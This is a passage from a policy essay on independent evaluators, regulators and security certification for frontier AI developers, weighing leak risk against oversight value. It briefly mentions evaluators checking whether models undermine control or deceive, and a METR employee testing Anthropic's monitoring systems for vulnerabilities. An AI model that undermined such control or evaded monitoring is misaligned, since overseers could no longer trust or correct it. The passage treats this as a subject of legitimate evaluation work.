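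OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers work by METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations that study how AI models behave, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's own tests of deception and similar behaviour.

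OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) praised the choice of organisations but agreed that the access fell short of Altman's pledge.

For theft, what these projects study matters more than how much access they have. Apollo and Transluce are studying whether models behave as intended, not whether a foreign intelligence service could copy their weights. Their reports could replace some of what a company now publishes about a model's dangers, but not what it publishes about security.

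### More readers, more targets for spies

Anyone who reads a confidential report could leak it, sell it or lose it to a hacker. The danger an extra reader adds depends on how many people already know. In the earlier example, in which 200 employees read a complete risk report, the chance that all of them kept it secret was 36.7%. Adding six equally careful evaluators would lower that only to 35.6%. If each evaluator had only a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the overall chance would fall to 27%.

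An office that collects reports from many companies is a greater concern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European code say they assumed its rules for the most advanced models would cover 5 to 15 developers. A spy inside the AI Office could therefore compare the models, defences and plans of all the developers that follow the code, which is more than any single company's announcement reveals.

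Officials and evaluators can reduce the risk by reading material on a company's premises and taking no copies away. Anthropic and OpenAI have their embedded evaluators work on site. Regulators can also collect less information. California's confidential summaries don't have to name a model or describe how the company guards it, whereas the European reports have to describe security in full. An official who wants to know whether a company is taking an unacceptable risk may need summaries like California's often and full security descriptions only occasionally.

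A leak from a regulator also informs fewer attackers than an announcement, which reaches every government. The leak helps the state that planted the spy. The states best able to spy on a regulator may well have sources inside the developers too, in which case they would learn little more from the regulator. Telling a regulator instead of the public has less of an advantage if the regulator's security is much weaker than the company's, because spies would get detailed files that they couldn't otherwise have reached.

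### Readers whom a company can influence or ignore

Before METR's embedded work began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked in a research centre that also hosted some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

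Anthropic's policy excludes some of these conflicts. Reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in the company, or family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there, though ordinary friendships are allowed. METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly, judging that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. But METR could make that judgment because Anthropic had let it see the evidence, and a company could choose a more agreeable reviewer next time.

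A law could prevent that by requiring companies to admit evaluators, which Amodei has proposed as one of his principles for legislation. But governments can also fail to make good use of what they are told. The people who led the drafting of the European code wrote in 2025 that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them, and that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the forefront of AI. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. In California, SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but does not specify what to do with the summaries about internal use, so an official could file away a warning about a dangerous unreleased model without acting on it and break no rule.

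Reviewers who are allowed to report to a regulator as well as publish can reach someone with the power to act. Those who are allowed to do neither depend on the company's goodwill.

### A verdict that the public cannot check

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so readers had to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

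Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. A state trying to catch up in AI could use the same information, so the redactions may have protected against states as well as commercial rivals. But a company can also keep secrets for purely commercial reasons, and the public can't easily tell when it is doing so.

METR limited the problem by disclosing how far its findings relied on redacted information and listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers can then give a verdict less weight if the evaluators had little time or couldn't see an important system.

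The value of a reviewer's approval depends mainly on how often the reviewer would approve a company that should fail. Suppose outsiders think a company has a 50% chance of meeting its security standard, and a careful reviewer approves 90% of companies that meet the standard and 20% of those that don't. After an approval, the chance that the company meets the standard is 90/(90 + 20), or 82%. If friendship or pressure leads the reviewer to approve 60% of the companies that should fail, that chance is only 60%. Approvals from two careful reviewers who reached their verdicts independently would raise it to 95%, but a second approval would add much less if both reviewers had the same friends and saw the same selected evidence.

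A trusted reviewer could have helped settle part of the dispute over cloud providers by inspecting the data centres and reporting confidentially whether someone there could extract the weights. But Habryka and Karnofsky also disagreed about who counted as an insider. An inspection could not have settled that, because they were arguing about what Anthropic had promised the public.

### Certifying security without naming a model

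A reviewer could certify that a company meets a security standard without revealing which model required it. The certificate would have to cover all the company's weights and be issued on a date set in advance. It might read: "On 1 March, every model this company held had at least the protection that its policy requires." A thief would learn that theft had probably become harder, but not which model to take. If the company asked for a certificate only after a model crossed a threshold, the date would reveal which model it was.

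METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that reviewers can work this way. METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, with access to each company's most capable internal models. Because METR assessed all four companies over the same period, the report's date did not indicate that any one of them had built something new. But the report concerned models that might act against their developers, so a security certificate would need different tests and probably different experts.

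California and New York both considered something close to a certificate. An earlier draft of California's *SB 53* (2025) would have required an independent audit every year from 2030 of whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent a summary to the state's attorney general, and the public would have had no right to see it. New York's bill also called for outside auditors at first, but legislators removed both requirements. Anthropic has promised an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but not of how well its defences work.

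The certificate would also need a demanding standard. The European code requires protection against insiders and against thieves comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A determined intelligence service could spend far more. A certificate for meeting that minimum would be little evidence of protection against state attackers. If it named the level, they could also learn which attackers the defences were not built to stop, as they could from Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement.

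An auditor would have to test the defences as well as read about them, because written descriptions could miss vulnerabilities. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security and monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

A failed audit is harder to handle than a successful one. If the auditor announced a failure immediately, thieves would know to hurry. The auditor could instead tell the company and a regulator privately, allow a fixed time for repairs, and publish the failure without details if the company missed the deadline. But thieves and the public would notice a missing certificate, so the auditor would have to issue the same statement on the usual date in either case, saying that the company had either passed or was still within its repair period. This would hide a recent failure, but it would also make every certificate less reassuring.

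A hospital or a bank also can't learn from a certificate that a model able to attack its systems will soon be on sale. The developer would still have to announce what the model can do, but it could let the auditor report on its defences.
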